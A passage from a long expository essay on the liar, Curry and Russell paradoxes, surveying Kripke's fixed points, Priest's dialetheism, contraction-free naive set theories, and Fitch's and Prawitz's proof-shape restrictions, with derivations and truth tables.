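- s₁: 1 is greater than 0.
- s₂: s₁ is true.
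- s₃: s₂ is not true.
- L: L is not true.

At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, T is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage, false of those that were false, and undefined for the rest.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | true | true | true | true |
| s₂ | undefined | true | true | true |
| s₃ | undefined | undefined | false | false |
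| L | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The learner can evaluate s₁ without understanding "true". This gives s₂ a value at stage 1, which gives s₃ a value at stage 2. L can get a value only if T already has a value for L, which requires L to have had a value at an earlier stage, so there is no first stage at which L could get one.

Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because Kleene's rules never assign a value on the basis that another sentence lacks one. These four sentences don't change after stage 2, but others take longer. No finite stage gives a value to every sentence in the series "s₁ is true", "'s₁ is true' is true" and so on. A sentence stating that everything in this series is true gets its value at a further stage, where T combines the results of all the finite ones. The process can continue in the same way past that stage, but it must eventually stop because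 it runs out of sentences it can decide. At that point T⟨A⟩ and A have the same value for every sentence A. Kripke calls this the smallest fixed point, and calls the sentences that have a value there "grounded".

The stages also handle the example of Dean and Nixon, which Tarski's hierarchy could not. If Dean made one plainly true statement about Watergate and Nixon's other statements were plainly false, Nixon's claim about Dean becomes false at stage 1, and Dean's claim about Nixon becomes true at stage 2. Neither man has to choose a level for "false", because the facts determine the level.

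### Two kinds of fixed point

The diagonal lemma produces the sentence L as a fixed point of the formula ¬T(y) in a single step, whatever T means. Kripke's fixed point is an interpretation of the word "true" that is left unchanged by his operation, which turns one interpretation into the next. Reaching it from stage 0 depends on the operation never withdrawing a value. Diagonalisation has no such requirement, so it works for "not true" as easily as for "even". Kripke's theory contains both kinds of fixed point, since the diagonal lemma supplies L and the stages then leave it undefined.

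Priest describes a version of the stages for LP in which T is both true and false of every sentence at stage 0, and later stages remove values. Since s₁ is true and not false, T becomes true and not false of s₁ at stage 1, but L always keeps both values. When the process ends, the sentences that are both true and false are exactly those that Kripke leaves undefined. The two theories therefore agree about every grounded sentence.

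Some ungrounded sentences are not paradoxical. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is a sentence τ equivalent to T⟨τ⟩. It has no value in the smallest fixed point, but it stays true if we start the stages with T true of τ, and it stays false if we start with T false of τ. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that has no value in any fixed point, and L is such a sentence.

Castaldo (2021), in *Fixed-point models for paradoxical predicates*, points out that no single fixed point separates liars from truth-tellers, so we have to compare several. Albert Visser's models with four values can make L both true and false and τ neither. In Castaldo's view, such models lose the idea that truth rests on facts that don't involve truth. For example, "L or τ" is then true and not false, because L is true and τ isn't false, yet no fact outside the two sentences supports it.

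### The case for each view

Priest contends that the arguments are sound as they stand. Capture and release seem to be part of what "true" means, and each step to the contradiction seems valid. After two and a half thousand years, logicians still don't agree on which step is wrong. Tarski thought that English meets the conditions for the paradox and therefore has no consistent formal theory. Dialetheists agree and conclude that the correct theory is inconsistent.

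The lack of agreement is weak evidence, because there is no agreement on dialetheism either. Relying on what seems valid is also a problem for Priest, since disjunctive syllogism seems as valid as reductio. Priest says that disjunctive syllogism fails only when a true contradiction is involved, and that we rarely reason about those. That would explain why we trust the rule even if it isn't strictly valid.

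The case for gaps is that nothing settles whether L is true. To check "What Anna said is true", we find out what she said. If she was talking about the weather, we look outside. If she was talking about the truth of another remark, we check that remark next. Usually we reach a sentence that isn't about truth, but with L we only come back to L. On this view, reductio works only for claims that must be either right or wrong, and T⟨L⟩ isn't one of them. The fact that T⟨L⟩ implies its own negation therefore doesn't show that the negation is true.

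Kripke's theory also explains how the facts can make an ordinary statement paradoxical. Suppose that Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Suppose also that half of Nixon's assertions about it are true and half are false, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Jones's statement is then true if and only if it is false, although nothing is wrong with its wording. In another of Kripke's examples, Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and considered Moore's "no" the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. If Russell was right that everything else Moore had said was true, the answer was paradoxical. Such cases are a reason not to ban paradoxical sentences by their form, but they don't favour gaps over dialetheism, since Priest can count the same sentences as both true and false.

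### Strengthened liars

A simple gap theory handles "This sentence is false" but not L, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true. Adding a fourth status doesn't help, because we can then write the sentence "This sentence is false, or neither true nor false, or has the fourth status". Priest infers that however we divide sentences into the truths and the rest, some liar sentence belongs to both groups.

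Kripke's theory avoids the contradiction because "L is not true" is undefined too. But then nobody can assert in Kripke's language that L is not true. Nor can anyone assert there that L is neither true nor false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the liar explains:

1. ¬(T⟨L⟩ ∨ T⟨¬L⟩) (L is neither true nor false)
2. ¬T⟨L⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨¬L⟩ (from 1, by De Morgan's law)
3. ¬L ∧ ¬¬L (from 2, replacing T⟨A⟩ with A)
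4. ¬L ∧ L (from 3, cancelling the double negation)
5. T⟨¬L⟩ ∧ T⟨L⟩ (from 4, by capture: L is both true and false)

Every step also works in reverse, so "neither" and "both" are equivalent inside the language. A dialetheist can accept both descriptions of L, but a gap theorist has to reject them and can't do so by asserting their negations.

Kripke accepted that one needs a richer language to describe the stages and to state that L never becomes true, and he conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us". He defended his theory by suggesting that the smallest fixed point describes how people use "true" before they reflect on the paradoxes, and that words like "grounded" belong to a later stage of the language. That is plausible for everyday speech, but English now includes those words, and theorists use them.

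Kripke also considers changing T once the stages have ended, so that it is false of every sentence it isn't true of. "L is not true" then becomes true. L is that sentence, so L is true but T doesn't apply to it, and capture fails. Hartry Field instead adds a word for "determinately", which lets a gap theorist assert that L is not determinately true. Describing "This sentence is not determinately true" then requires a stronger sense of "determinately", and Field provides an endless series of these.

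### Disagreement and "only true"

Dialetheists can easily say that L is both true and false, but it is harder for them to say that a sentence is not both. For example, if an engineer says that a bridge is safe and a dialetheist replies that it is not, the reply doesn't rule out in LP that the bridge is also safe.

Adding the word "only" doesn't help. Let "A is only true" mean T⟨A⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨¬A⟩. For the liar sentence L, T⟨L⟩ and T⟨¬L⟩ both have the value b, so the conjunction does too. L is therefore only true, although it is also false.

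Priest replies in *What If?* that nobody can guarantee consistency by stating it. Adding an axiom that his system was consistent would not have helped Frege. A classical logician can at most ensure that any contradiction leads to triviality, and a dialetheist can do the same for chosen sentences by adopting a rule that, for example, "The bridge is safe" and its negation together entail everything. This meets the demand for a guarantee, but it is an indirect way to express disagreement about whether the bridge is safe.

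A more direct reply treats denying a claim as a different act from asserting its negation. Bremer, in *Why and how to be a Dialetheist*, uses principles of assertion and denial to defend dialetheism against the charge that it is irrational or refutes itself. A dialetheist could then deny that the bridge is safe while asserting both L and ¬L. Gap theorists also need denial, to reject L without asserting ¬L. But denial is an act and not part of a sentence's content, so it can't appear inside a longer sentence, for instance after "if".

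One can put the missing content into the language with a consistency operator, ∘. If A has just one of the two truth values, ∘A is only true, and if A has both, ∘A is only false. A ∧ ∘A then expresses that A is only true, and it is not true of the liar sentence. However, ∘ also lets us define a stronger negation, †A, as ¬A ∧ ∘A:

| A | ¬A | ∘A | †A |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | f | t | f |
| b | b | f | f |
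| f | t | t | t |

Diagonalisation gives a sentence X equivalent to †T⟨X⟩. If T⟨X⟩ is true, with or without also being false, X is only false, which contradicts release. If T⟨X⟩ is only false, X is true, which contradicts capture. A theory with ∘, capture and release is therefore trivial. Kripke's theory similarly cannot include an operator that turns "undefined" into "true". Such an operator would make some sentences true because others lacked a value, and a later stage could then overturn the result.

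Priest therefore considers keeping ∘ and weakening the principle about truth. T⟨A⟩ and A are still equivalent, but only in the sense given by the conditional ¬A ∨ B, for which modus ponens fails in LP. One can infer A from T⟨A⟩ only with the further premise ∘T⟨A⟩. Priest tentatively ranks this option above those that keep capture and release. But it makes "true" less useful, because someone who believes that everything in a theory is true can no longer infer the theory's claims from that alone. Priest suggests generalising without "true", as in "for every p, if the theory states that p, then p".

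### Recovering everyday inferences

In LP, if the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and they are not in the kitchen, we can't infer that they are in the car. We also can't restore modus ponens for ¬A ∨ B, because adding that rule turns LP into classical logic. Kripke's theory keeps both inferences, but with Kleene's rules it has no logical truths, because any sentence is undefined when all its parts are. Kripke mentions an alternative, Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations, which keeps every classical theorem. With supervaluations, L ∨ ¬L is true although neither L nor ¬L is, so proof by cases fails.

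Gap theorists can recover classical reasoning where there are no gaps. A ∨ ¬A is true exactly when A has a value, so they can add it as a premise for each sentence they need. All these premises hold in arithmetic without the word "true". No added premise can recover classical reasoning in LP, because any premise is true when every sentence is both true and false.

Priest instead treats disjunctive syllogism as a default, much as we assume that a dog has four legs until we learn otherwise. In a more exact version, we ignore any interpretation that contains more contradictions than the premises require. The premises about the keys don't require a contradiction, so it follows that the keys are in the car. This still follows if we add the unrelated contradiction about L, but not if we add the premise that the keys are in the kitchen. When the premises are consistent, the method gives exactly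 the classical conclusions.

Priest had claimed that this method never makes a non-trivial theory trivial, but Crabbe (2011) found counterexamples. Suppose that everything is either both red and not red, or both round and not round, and that at least one thing is contradictory in both ways. The interpretations with the fewest contradictions have just one object, which is contradictory in both ways, so if the language has no other predicates, every sentence is true in them. Priest fixes this by going back to ordinary LP whenever the method gives a trivial result, and Diderik Batens avoids the problem by measuring inconsistency differently.

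With ∘ in the language, we can state the assumption of consistency explicitly. Any classically valid argument becomes valid in LP if we add ∘A for each premise A. *Paraclassical Logics with Two Negations* (2026) similarly recovers classical logic in a different system by assuming that the formulas in an argument are classical.

Set theory is harder to recover, because Russell's set R also affects the standard axioms. Zermelo's separation axiom lets us select members of a set z by any condition, including "R ∈ R". The resulting instance of the axiom is that a thing belongs to the new set if and only if it belongs to z and R ∈ R. For members of z, the second half of this equivalence is both true and false, so the equivalence is too. We therefore can't assume that Zermelo's axioms are only true. To solve this, Priest constructs interpretations of naive set theory in which every theorem of standard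 set theory is at least true.

### The conditional that remains

Reading "if A then B" as ¬A ∨ B blocks Curry's paradox in both theories, because modus ponens fails in LP and conditional proof fails in Kripke's theory. But this is a poor reading of the ordinary "if". For example, suppose that if John is in Paris, he is in France, and that if he is in Istanbul, he is in Turkey. On this reading, it follows in both theories that either he is in Turkey if he is in Paris, or he is in France if he is in Istanbul.

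Suppose we add a separate conditional with modus ponens, and let C be a Curry sentence for "Paris is in Peru". Priest's treatment of the liar doesn't work for C. If C were both true and false, it would be true, and so would "if C, then Paris is in Peru", so by modus ponens we could conclude that Paris is in Peru. If the conditional also has contraction, we can't leave C without a value either, because the five-line lemma proves C without any assumptions.

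Priest's weaker principle about truth allows a conditional with both rules, since it no longer lets us infer C from T⟨C⟩. Logicians who want to keep capture and release, such as Field and Jc Beall, need a conditional without contraction.

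## Restricting contraction and the rules for "if"

Contraction for the conditional is a single step in the five-line lemma behind Curry's paradox. Logicians who want to keep naive truth or naive comprehension can split this step up, which gives them several rules they could reject.

### Where Curry's argument uses an assumption twice

Let c be the set {x : x ∈ x → P}, and let C be the sentence c ∈ c, which is interchangeable with C → P. If we list an assumption once for each time we use it, the derivation is:

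1. C ⊢ C (identity)
2. C ⊢ C → P (from 1, by comprehension)
3. C, C ⊢ P (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)
4. C ⊢ P (from 3, by contraction: **the derivation stops here if we may use each assumption only once**)
5. ⊢ C → P (from 4, by conditional proof)
6. ⊢ C (from 5, by comprehension)
7. ⊢ P (from 5 and 6, by modus ponens)

At line 3, one copy of C supplies the conditional and the other supplies its antecedent. Without contraction, conditional proof applied to line 3 removes only one copy and gives C ⊢ C → P, which is line 2 again. Removing the second copy gives ⊢ C → (C → P). Since C → P is interchangeable with C, this is equivalent to ⊢ C → C.

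Logicians who reject contraction can keep modus ponens if they count how many times each assumption is used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they say that if A → B and A each follow from one copy of C, then B follows from two copies. The more familiar version, in which B follows from a single copy, already assumes contraction.

### Two kinds of "and"

Once "A, A" differs from "A", the word "and" becomes ambiguous. Suppose Anna has one ten-euro note, and a museum ticket and a lunch cost ten euros each. She can afford the ticket and she can afford the lunch, but she can't afford both. Logicians without contraction therefore use two connectives, the additive ∧ and the multiplicative ⊗.

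| | A ∧ B | A ⊗ B |
|---|---|---|
| To prove it | Prove A and B from the same assumptions Γ | Prove A from Γ and B from Δ, and list both Γ and Δ |
| To use it | Use A or use B, but not both | Use A and B together |
| "A and A" from one copy of A | Yes | No |
| B from "(A → B) and A" | No | Yes |

The comma between assumptions behaves like ⊗. Given weakening, contraction would make the two connectives equivalent, so classical and intuitionistic logic need only one.

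The distinction between additive and multiplicative "and" blocks the argument by Meyer, Routley and Dunn that reintroduced contraction through "and". Their argument requires C to be interchangeable with "C and C", and modus ponens to hold as a single conditional. Additive "and" meets only the first requirement, and multiplicative "and" meets only the second.

Contradictions also come in two kinds. Let ρ be Russell's sentence R ∈ R. Since ρ implies its own negation, one copy of ρ yields ρ ∧ ¬ρ. This isn't absurd, because we can use either half but not both. The absurd contradiction is ρ ⊗ ¬ρ, which takes two copies of ρ to derive.

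### Duplication in terms and in proofs

A logic without contraction still allows diagonalisation. Contraction concerns how often a proof uses an assumption, whereas the diagonal step, which Higuchi describes in general as duplicating an input, only repeats a variable in the condition x ∈ x. Terui (2026), in *On the Consistency of Naive Set Theories over Substructural and Fuzzy Logics*, constructs a fixed point for any formula A(p), where p is a blank for a sentence. Let r be {x : A(x ∈ x)}. By comprehension, r ∈ r is interchangeable with A(r ∈ r).

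We can write proofs as lambda terms, with a variable for each assumption. A proof that uses each assumption at most once is then a term in which each λ binds at most one occurrence of its variable. The term λx.xx breaks this condition because it binds x twice, so proofs cannot use self-application, although x ∈ x is still a formula.

Comprehension even lets us define a set in terms of itself. *Fixpoint theorem in linear set theory* (Shirahata, 1999) proves that for every formula A(x, y) there is a set f such that x ∈ f and A(x, f) follow from each other. To construct f, let s be the set of pairs ⟨u, v⟩ that satisfy A(u, {w : ⟨w, v⟩ ∈ v}), and let f be {w : ⟨w, s⟩ ∈ s}.

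1. x ∈ f if and only if ⟨x, s⟩ ∈ s (definition of f)
2. ⟨x, s⟩ ∈ s if and only if A(x, {w : ⟨w, s⟩ ∈ s}) (definition of s, with s for v)
3. x ∈ f if and only if A(x, f) (from 1 and 2, since the set in line 2 is f)

Here s occurs inside a pair that we test for membership in s, much as the term W is applied to itself in the lambda calculus. The full proof uses some equations between pairs more than once, which is allowed because contraction holds for equations even in this logic. We can prove (s = s) ⊗ (s = s) without assumptions, and one use of s = t then turns it into (s = t) ⊗ (s = t).

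### Why naive comprehension is consistent without contraction

V. N. Grishin introduced naive set theory without contraction in 1974. The theory is consistent because every theorem has a proof without the cut rule (a result called cut elimination), and cut is the only rule that could produce an absurdity from no assumptions.

Gentzen's method of eliminating cuts doesn't work with comprehension. The method replaces a cut on a formula with cuts on the formula's parts, and it must end because formulas can't keep getting shorter. Comprehension turns a cut on t ∈ {x : A(x)} into a cut on A(t), which can be longer. For example, if c is {x : x ∈ x → P}, a cut on c ∈ c becomes a cut on c ∈ c → P.

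The solution is to measure the size of the proofs instead. Suppose one proof derives t ∈ {x : A(x)} from A(t), and another starts by turning t ∈ {x : A(x)} back into A(t). To eliminate the cut between them, we omit both steps and join the proofs at A(t), which makes the whole proof smaller. If contraction were allowed, the second proof could use A twice and then merge the two copies. We would then have to insert the proof of A in two places, and the result could be larger than the original. Without contraction, each new cut joins proofs whose total size is smaller than that of the original pair, so the process must end.

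This argument needs only ordinary induction on the size of proofs. As Shirahata notes, a theory with such a simple consistency proof must be much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

One can also remove contraction from David Nelson's constructive logic, in which refuting "A and B" requires refuting A or refuting B. Akama and Miyamoto (2008), in *Curry and Fitch on Paradox*, do this by letting conditional proof remove only one occurrence of an assumption, so a proof that uses C twice still depends on C. This blocks Curry's derivation. *Curry's paradox in contractionless constructive logic* (1996) discusses whether naive set theory is consistent in this logic. Grishin's result doesn't settle the question by itself, because Nelson's logic has additional rules for negation.

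### How much mathematics survives

Grishin's theory has a set for every condition, and it counts t and u as equal if u belongs to every set that t belongs to. But Terui's 2026 paper explains that the theory proves t = u only if t and u are the same expression, so it can't even prove that a ∪ b = b ∪ a.

The obvious remedy is extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are equal. But Grishin found that it restores contraction. Let V be the set of everything, and let A be any sentence:

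1. A ⊢ {x : A} = V (by extensionality, since everything belongs to {x : A} if A holds)
2. {x : A} = V ⊢ A (everything belongs to V, so everything belongs to {x : A})
3. {x : A} = V ⊢ ({x : A} = V) ⊗ ({x : A} = V) (contraction for equations)
4. A ⊢ A ⊗ A (from 1, 2 and 3)

Line 4 is contraction for A, so Curry's paradox returns. Line 1 applies extensionality under the assumption A. Shirahata left open whether the theory would be consistent with a weaker form of extensionality, which applies only when we can prove, without assumptions, that the two sets have the same members.

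The theory handles arithmetic better. Let 0 be the empty set, and let the successor of y be the pair ⟨∅, y⟩. Shirahata's theorem provides a set N such that x belongs to N if and only if x is 0 or the successor of a member of N. It also provides sets that represent addition and multiplication. The theory can then prove 2 + 3 = 5 and, more generally, every true sentence stating that a particular computation has a certain result, and it proves no false sentences of this kind. Since "this program halts" is such a sentence, no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

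The theory lacks induction. N satisfies the condition that defines it, but nothing in the theory ensures that N is the smallest such set. We therefore can't conclude that a property holds of every member of N because it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. For example, the theory proves 0 + n = n for each particular n, but we can't use the usual proof that the equation holds for every n in N.

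Terui's *Light Affine Set Theory* (2004) recovers some induction with an idea of Jean-Yves Girard's. An assumption marked with an exclamation mark, !A, may be used any number of times. But if we could always infer A from !A, we could derive a contradiction. Let D be interchangeable with !¬D. Then !¬D would yield both D and ¬D, and since contraction is allowed for !¬D, one copy would lead to absurdity. We could therefore prove ¬D, then !¬D, and finally D. To prevent this, light affine set theory has a second mark, §, and lets us infer only §A from !A.

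In this theory, a number is anything that belongs to every set that contains 0 and is closed under successor. Proving that such a set contains 3 takes three uses of the assumption that it is closed, so that assumption is written with the exclamation mark. Induction then gives §A(t) instead of A(t). The theory proves that any two numbers have a sum, with one § in front of the conclusion, and a product, with three §s in front of the conclusion.

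Terui proves that the functions on strings of zeros and ones that this theory can prove total are exactly those computable in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. To show that the theory proves every such function total, Terui describes the steps of a Turing machine in it. For the converse, Terui reads each proof as a program and bounds its running time by the proof's size and how deeply its marks are nested. The theory therefore can't prove total the function that turns a string of length n into 2ⁿ zeros, because writing out the answer takes more than polynomially many steps. The link to polynomial time makes the theory interesting as a theory of computation, but it also keeps the theory from proving that 2ⁿ always exists, which Peano arithmetic proves easily.

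### White's proof and infinite-valued logic

Łukasiewicz's logic with every real number from 0 to 1 as a value also lacks contraction and is stronger than Grishin's. Thoralf Skolem proposed it as a basis for naive set theory after finding versions of Russell's paradox in all the finite-valued logics of this family. Skolem, and later C. C. Chang and Jens Erik Fenstad, proved consistency only for restricted forms of comprehension. White (1979) offered a proof for the full theory in *The consistency of the axiom of comprehension in the infinite-valued predicate logic*.

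Logicians accepted the proof for a long time, until Terui found a gap in it and circulated a note. According to Terui's 2026 paper, specialists now more or less agree about the gap, and the consistency of the full theory is an open problem. Terui thinks the theory is quite possibly inconsistent, and it certainly becomes inconsistent if induction on N is added.

Without quantifiers, the logic is consistent with a fixed point for every formula. Terui proves this from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous function from an n-dimensional cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. A proof of an absurdity would involve only finitely many sentences, say n. Assigning each sentence a value between 0 and 1 gives a point in the cube, and we can then recompute each sentence's value from the assigned values. In Łukasiewicz's logic, small changes in the values of A and B make only small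 changes in the value of A → B, so this operation is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, it leaves some assignment unchanged, and that assignment satisfies all the fixed-point equivalences at once. For the liar, the operation takes x to 1 − x, which leaves ½ unchanged.

Terui also shows that this logic can't be strengthened: adding any further logical principle makes it inconsistent with having all these fixed points.

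The proof doesn't extend directly to set theory, because the value of "for all x, A(x)" is the greatest lower bound of infinitely many values, which can jump even when each of those values changes continuously. For example, t, t², t³ and so on all change continuously as t goes from 0 to 1, but their greatest lower bound is 0 for every t below 1 and is 1 when t is 1.

Terui avoids the problem by restricting a rule for "all". We may infer A(t) from "for all x, A(x)" only if t is a variable or a term without free variables. Each proof then involves only finitely many values, and Terui proves that the restricted theory is consistent with unrestricted comprehension. The theory still proves every true sentence about the result of a computation, but it can't prove that for every x there is a y equal to the successor of x, since that would require substituting "the successor of x" for y.

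### Does a fact run out when we use it?

Elia Zardini's 2011 theory of truth keeps modus ponens and rejects structural contraction, which blocks the liar and Curry's paradox in the same way.

The main objection is that using a fact in an argument doesn't use it up. Anna can spend her ten euros only once, but if the shop is shut, it stays shut however often we use that fact. The account of validity behind the general argument for cut also supports the objection, because the same situations satisfy "A, A" and "A".

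Degrees of truth may explain why it matters how many times a premise is used. In Łukasiewicz's logic, A ⊗ B has the value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If A is completely true, so is A ⊗ A, and we can use A as often as we like. If A has the value 0.9, two copies joined by ⊗ have the value 0.8 and five copies have the value 0.5. Each use of a partly true premise therefore weakens the conclusion. The liar sentence has the value ½, so two copies have the value 0, which agrees with the result that two copies lead to absurdity. This explanation only helps people who accept degrees of truth. Restall and Bacon also showed that adding naive truth to this logic makes arithmetic ω-inconsistent.

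Someone who rejects contraction in general can still use it for ordinary sentences by adding A → (A ⊗ A) as a premise. It is harder to explain why a sentence about truth should ever need this premise.

### Keeping contraction and limiting conditional proof

Hartry Field (2008) and Jc Beall (2009) kept structural contraction and the familiar form of modus ponens. They accept line 4 of Curry's derivation, C ⊢ P, but reject the step to line 5, ⊢ C → P. "Paris is in Peru" then follows from the Curry sentence, but this does no harm because we can't prove the Curry sentence without line 5. The SEP cites both as logicians who can use a new logic for properties while treating the paradoxes about sets in a more standard way, which leaves ordinary mathematics unchanged.

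Beall justifies limiting conditional proof by appealing to impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. C ⊢ P requires only that P be true at every possible world where C is true. The conditional C → P also depends on impossible worlds, so it can be untrue here because C is true and P untrue at one of them. Since C is interchangeable with C → P, both are true at that impossible world while P is untrue, so modus ponens fails there.

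A critic can ask why such a world should affect what "if" means in ours. One reply is that we reason about impossible suppositions, as when we ask what would follow if some law of logic failed. But the restriction also creates a practical problem, because we normally use conditional proof to report what we have derived, and on this view someone who derives B from A can't always assert "if A then B".

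### Conditionals without modus ponens

By 2015 Beall had moved to the opposite view, which keeps contraction for the conditional and rejects modus ponens. The reasoning behind lines 3 and 4 of Curry's derivation then fails, but contraction for the conditional leads directly from line 2 to line 5. Both C → P and C are therefore theorems, but P doesn't follow from them. To make this less strange, Beall connects logic with what we may accept and reject, and argues that a principle weaker than modus ponens is enough. In Priest's LP, for instance, A and ¬A ∨ B don't entail B, but they entail B ∨ (A ∧ ¬A). Someone who accepts the premises and rejects the idea that A is both true and false therefore has to accept B.

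Ruitenburg's *Constructive Logic and the Paradoxes* gives a reason for restricting modus ponens that doesn't come from the paradoxes. For intuitionists, a proof of A → B turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Gentzen objected that this explanation becomes circular when we reason from A → B as an assumption, because the assumption uses "if" to express that B is provable from A. In Ruitenburg's Basic Calculus, A → B means that a proof of B from A exists. If we have such a proof, we may assert A → B, so conditional proof is valid. But assuming that a proof exists doesn't give us one, so from A and A → B we can infer only ⊤ → B, where ⊤ is a trivial truth. We can read ⊤ → B as "B is provable".

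The calculus keeps contraction and the chaining of conditionals. With naive comprehension, Curry's argument becomes a proof of a version of Löb's theorem. Ruitenburg's proof uses extensionality, but a shorter proof does not. Let H be (⊤ → P) → P, which means that if P is provable, then P.

1. C ⊢ C → P (comprehension)
2. C ⊢ ⊤ → C (conditional proof)
3. C ⊢ ⊤ → P (from 1 and 2, by chaining the conditionals: **full modus ponens would give P here**)
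4. ⊢ C → (⊤ → P) (from 3, by conditional proof)
5. H ⊢ C → P (from 4 and H, by chaining the conditionals)
6. H ⊢ C (from 5, by comprehension)
7. H ⊢ ⊤ → P (from 3 and 6, by cut)

Line 7 means that if the provability of P implies P, then P is provable. Löb's theorem in Peano arithmetic has the same form. If we add full modus ponens, P follows from ⊤ → P, so H becomes a theorem for every P. Line 7 then gives ⊤ → P, and modus ponens gives P, which restores the paradox.

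John Myhill had earlier blocked Curry's argument with a series of conditionals, →₁, →₂, …, where A →ₙ B means that we can deduce B from A using only the rules for lower-numbered conditionals. Let C₁ be a Curry sentence interchangeable with C₁ →₁ P. Deducing P from C₁ requires modus ponens for →₁, so we can conclude C₁ →₂ P but not C₁ →₁ P, which we would need to derive C₁. Ruitenburg describes this as replacing a hierarchy of sets with a simpler hierarchy of implications. In Basic Calculus, putting "⊤ →" in front of a conditional has a similar effect to raising Myhill's number by one.

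Basic Calculus retains much of arithmetic. With axioms for addition and multiplication and a rule of induction, it proves that any two numbers are equal or one is smaller than the other. The main losses involve "if" and "all". From "everything is F" we can infer only that it is provable that a given thing is F. Naive set theory is less secure in Basic Calculus than in Grishin's logic, because Ruitenburg had no proof that it is consistent. Blocking Curry's argument at line 3 doesn't rule out deriving a contradiction in some other way.

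## Accepting only proofs of a certain shape

Most of the restrictions so far change a principle or a rule, so one can check a proof against them line by line. Frederic Fitch and the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz instead kept naive comprehension, contraction, conditional proof and modus ponens, but rejected some proofs built from them. In their systems, a proof can be correct at every line and still be rejected because of its overall structure.

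### Fitch's restrictions

As the logician Peter Schroeder-Heister notes, Fitch's work in 1936 made it well known that some paradoxes depend on contraction. Fitch nevertheless kept contraction in his 1952 textbook and imposed conditions on proofs as wholes, which he called the simple restriction and the special restriction. Let C again be interchangeable with C → P. In outline, Curry's derivation is:

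1. C ⊢ P (by the fixed point, modus ponens and contraction)
2. ⊢ C → P (from 1, by conditional proof)
3. ⊢ C (from 2, by comprehension: **the special restriction rejects the proof here**)
4. ⊢ P (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitch's system proves line 2, but the special restriction blocks the step to line 3. That step is an ordinary use of comprehension, but the proof began by assuming C and now has C as a result.

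Akama and Miyamoto find these restrictions rather ad hoc. Modus ponens doesn't hold in general under them, and joining two proofs that each satisfy them may produce a proof that doesn't. The system also has no rule for refuting "if A then B" from A and ¬B, an omission that Akama and Miyamoto trace to Curry's paradox. They think Fitch accepted such drawbacks because he wanted the strongest system he could prove consistent, whether or not it fitted a philosophy of mathematics.

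Their own proposal gives up on a fixed system. Logicians would use one set of rules until a paradox appeared and then replace the rules. They might first drop explosion because of Russell's sentence and later change the rules for "if" because of Curry's. This resembles what logicians have done since 1901, but it does not guarantee that the current rules are safe.

### Detours

Prawitz found a simpler condition, which he applied to Fitch's set theory in an appendix to his book *Natural Deduction* (1965). The condition relies on a system of rules that Gentzen had devised in the 1930s. Each logical word has introduction rules, for proving sentences that contain it, and elimination rules, for drawing consequences from them. For "if", these are conditional proof and modus ponens. Prawitz's version also has rules for sets:

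| | Introduction | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | If A leads to ⊥, infer ¬A and drop the assumption A | From A and ¬A, infer ⊥ |
| Sets | From φ(t), infer t ∈ {x : φ(x)} | From t ∈ {x : φ(x)}, infer φ(t) |

Gentzen regarded the introduction rules as definitions of the logical words and the elimination rules as consequences of those definitions. If this is right, introducing a word and then immediately eliminating it gains nothing. Suppose we prove "If the 8:10 does not run, Anna is late" by conditional proof, learn that the 8:10 is not running, and infer by modus ponens that Anna is late. We could have inferred this from the fact that the train isn't running, without the conditional.

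A proof contains a detour when one step introduces a logical word or set term and the next step eliminates it. A proof without detours is normal. We remove a detour through "if" or "not" by putting the proof of A wherever the longer proof assumed A. We remove a detour through a set term by deleting both steps, since the second only restores φ(t).

Prawitz proved that removing detours turns every proof in intuitionistic logic into a normal one, so accepting only normal proofs loses no theorems. The same restriction does lose theorems once the logic includes naive comprehension.

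### Russell's proof returns to itself

Let R be {x : x ∉ x}. The proof of absurdity uses the following four lines twice, so we can call them N:

1. R ∈ R (assumption)
2. R ∉ R (from 1, by set elimination)
3. ⊥ (from 1 and 2, by "not"-elimination)
4. R ∉ R (from 1 to 3, by "not"-introduction, dropping the assumption)

The whole proof, which Choi (2019), in *On Proof-Theoretic Approaches to the Paradoxes*, sets out in the same way as Prawitz, is then:

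1. R ∉ R (by N)
2. R ∉ R (by N again)
3. R ∈ R (from 2, by set introduction)
4. ⊥ (from 1 and 3, by "not"-elimination)

This proof contains a detour, because N ends by introducing "not" and line 4 eliminates it. To remove the detour, we go back to the steps inside N that lead from R ∈ R to absurdity, and replace the assumption R ∈ R with its proof from lines 2 and 3. N uses the assumption twice, so we need two copies of that proof:

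1. R ∉ R (by N)
2. R ∈ R (from 1, by set introduction)
3. R ∉ R (from 2, by set elimination)
4. R ∉ R (by N)
5. R ∈ R (from 4, by set introduction)
6. ⊥ (from 3 and 5, by "not"-elimination)

The detour through "not" is gone, but lines 2 and 3 now form a detour through a set term. Line 3 only repeats line 1, so we can delete lines 2 and 3 and use line 1 instead. This leaves lines 1, 4, 5 and 6, the four lines of the original proof.

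There was only one detour to remove each time, so removing detours in a different order wouldn't help. If we write the proofs as lambda terms and ignore the steps for sets, N is λx.xx and the whole proof is (λx.xx)(λx.xx), which reduces to itself forever.

### Why a normal proof cannot end in absurdity

Suppose that a normal proof ends in ⊥. We can show that it still depends on some assumption, so it doesn't prove ⊥ outright. The rules for "or" and "there is" need extra care, but the argument for the other rules is short:

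1. No rule introduces ⊥, so the last step is an elimination.
2. An elimination takes apart one of its premises, such as ¬A in the step from A and ¬A to ⊥. In a normal proof, this premise doesn't come from an introduction, so it is either an assumption or the result of another elimination.
3. If it is the result of another elimination, the same holds for the premise that this one takes apart. The proof is finite, so going upwards in this way we eventually reach an assumption.
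4. Dropping an assumption takes an introduction, and there are none between this assumption and ⊥. The proof therefore still depends on the assumption.

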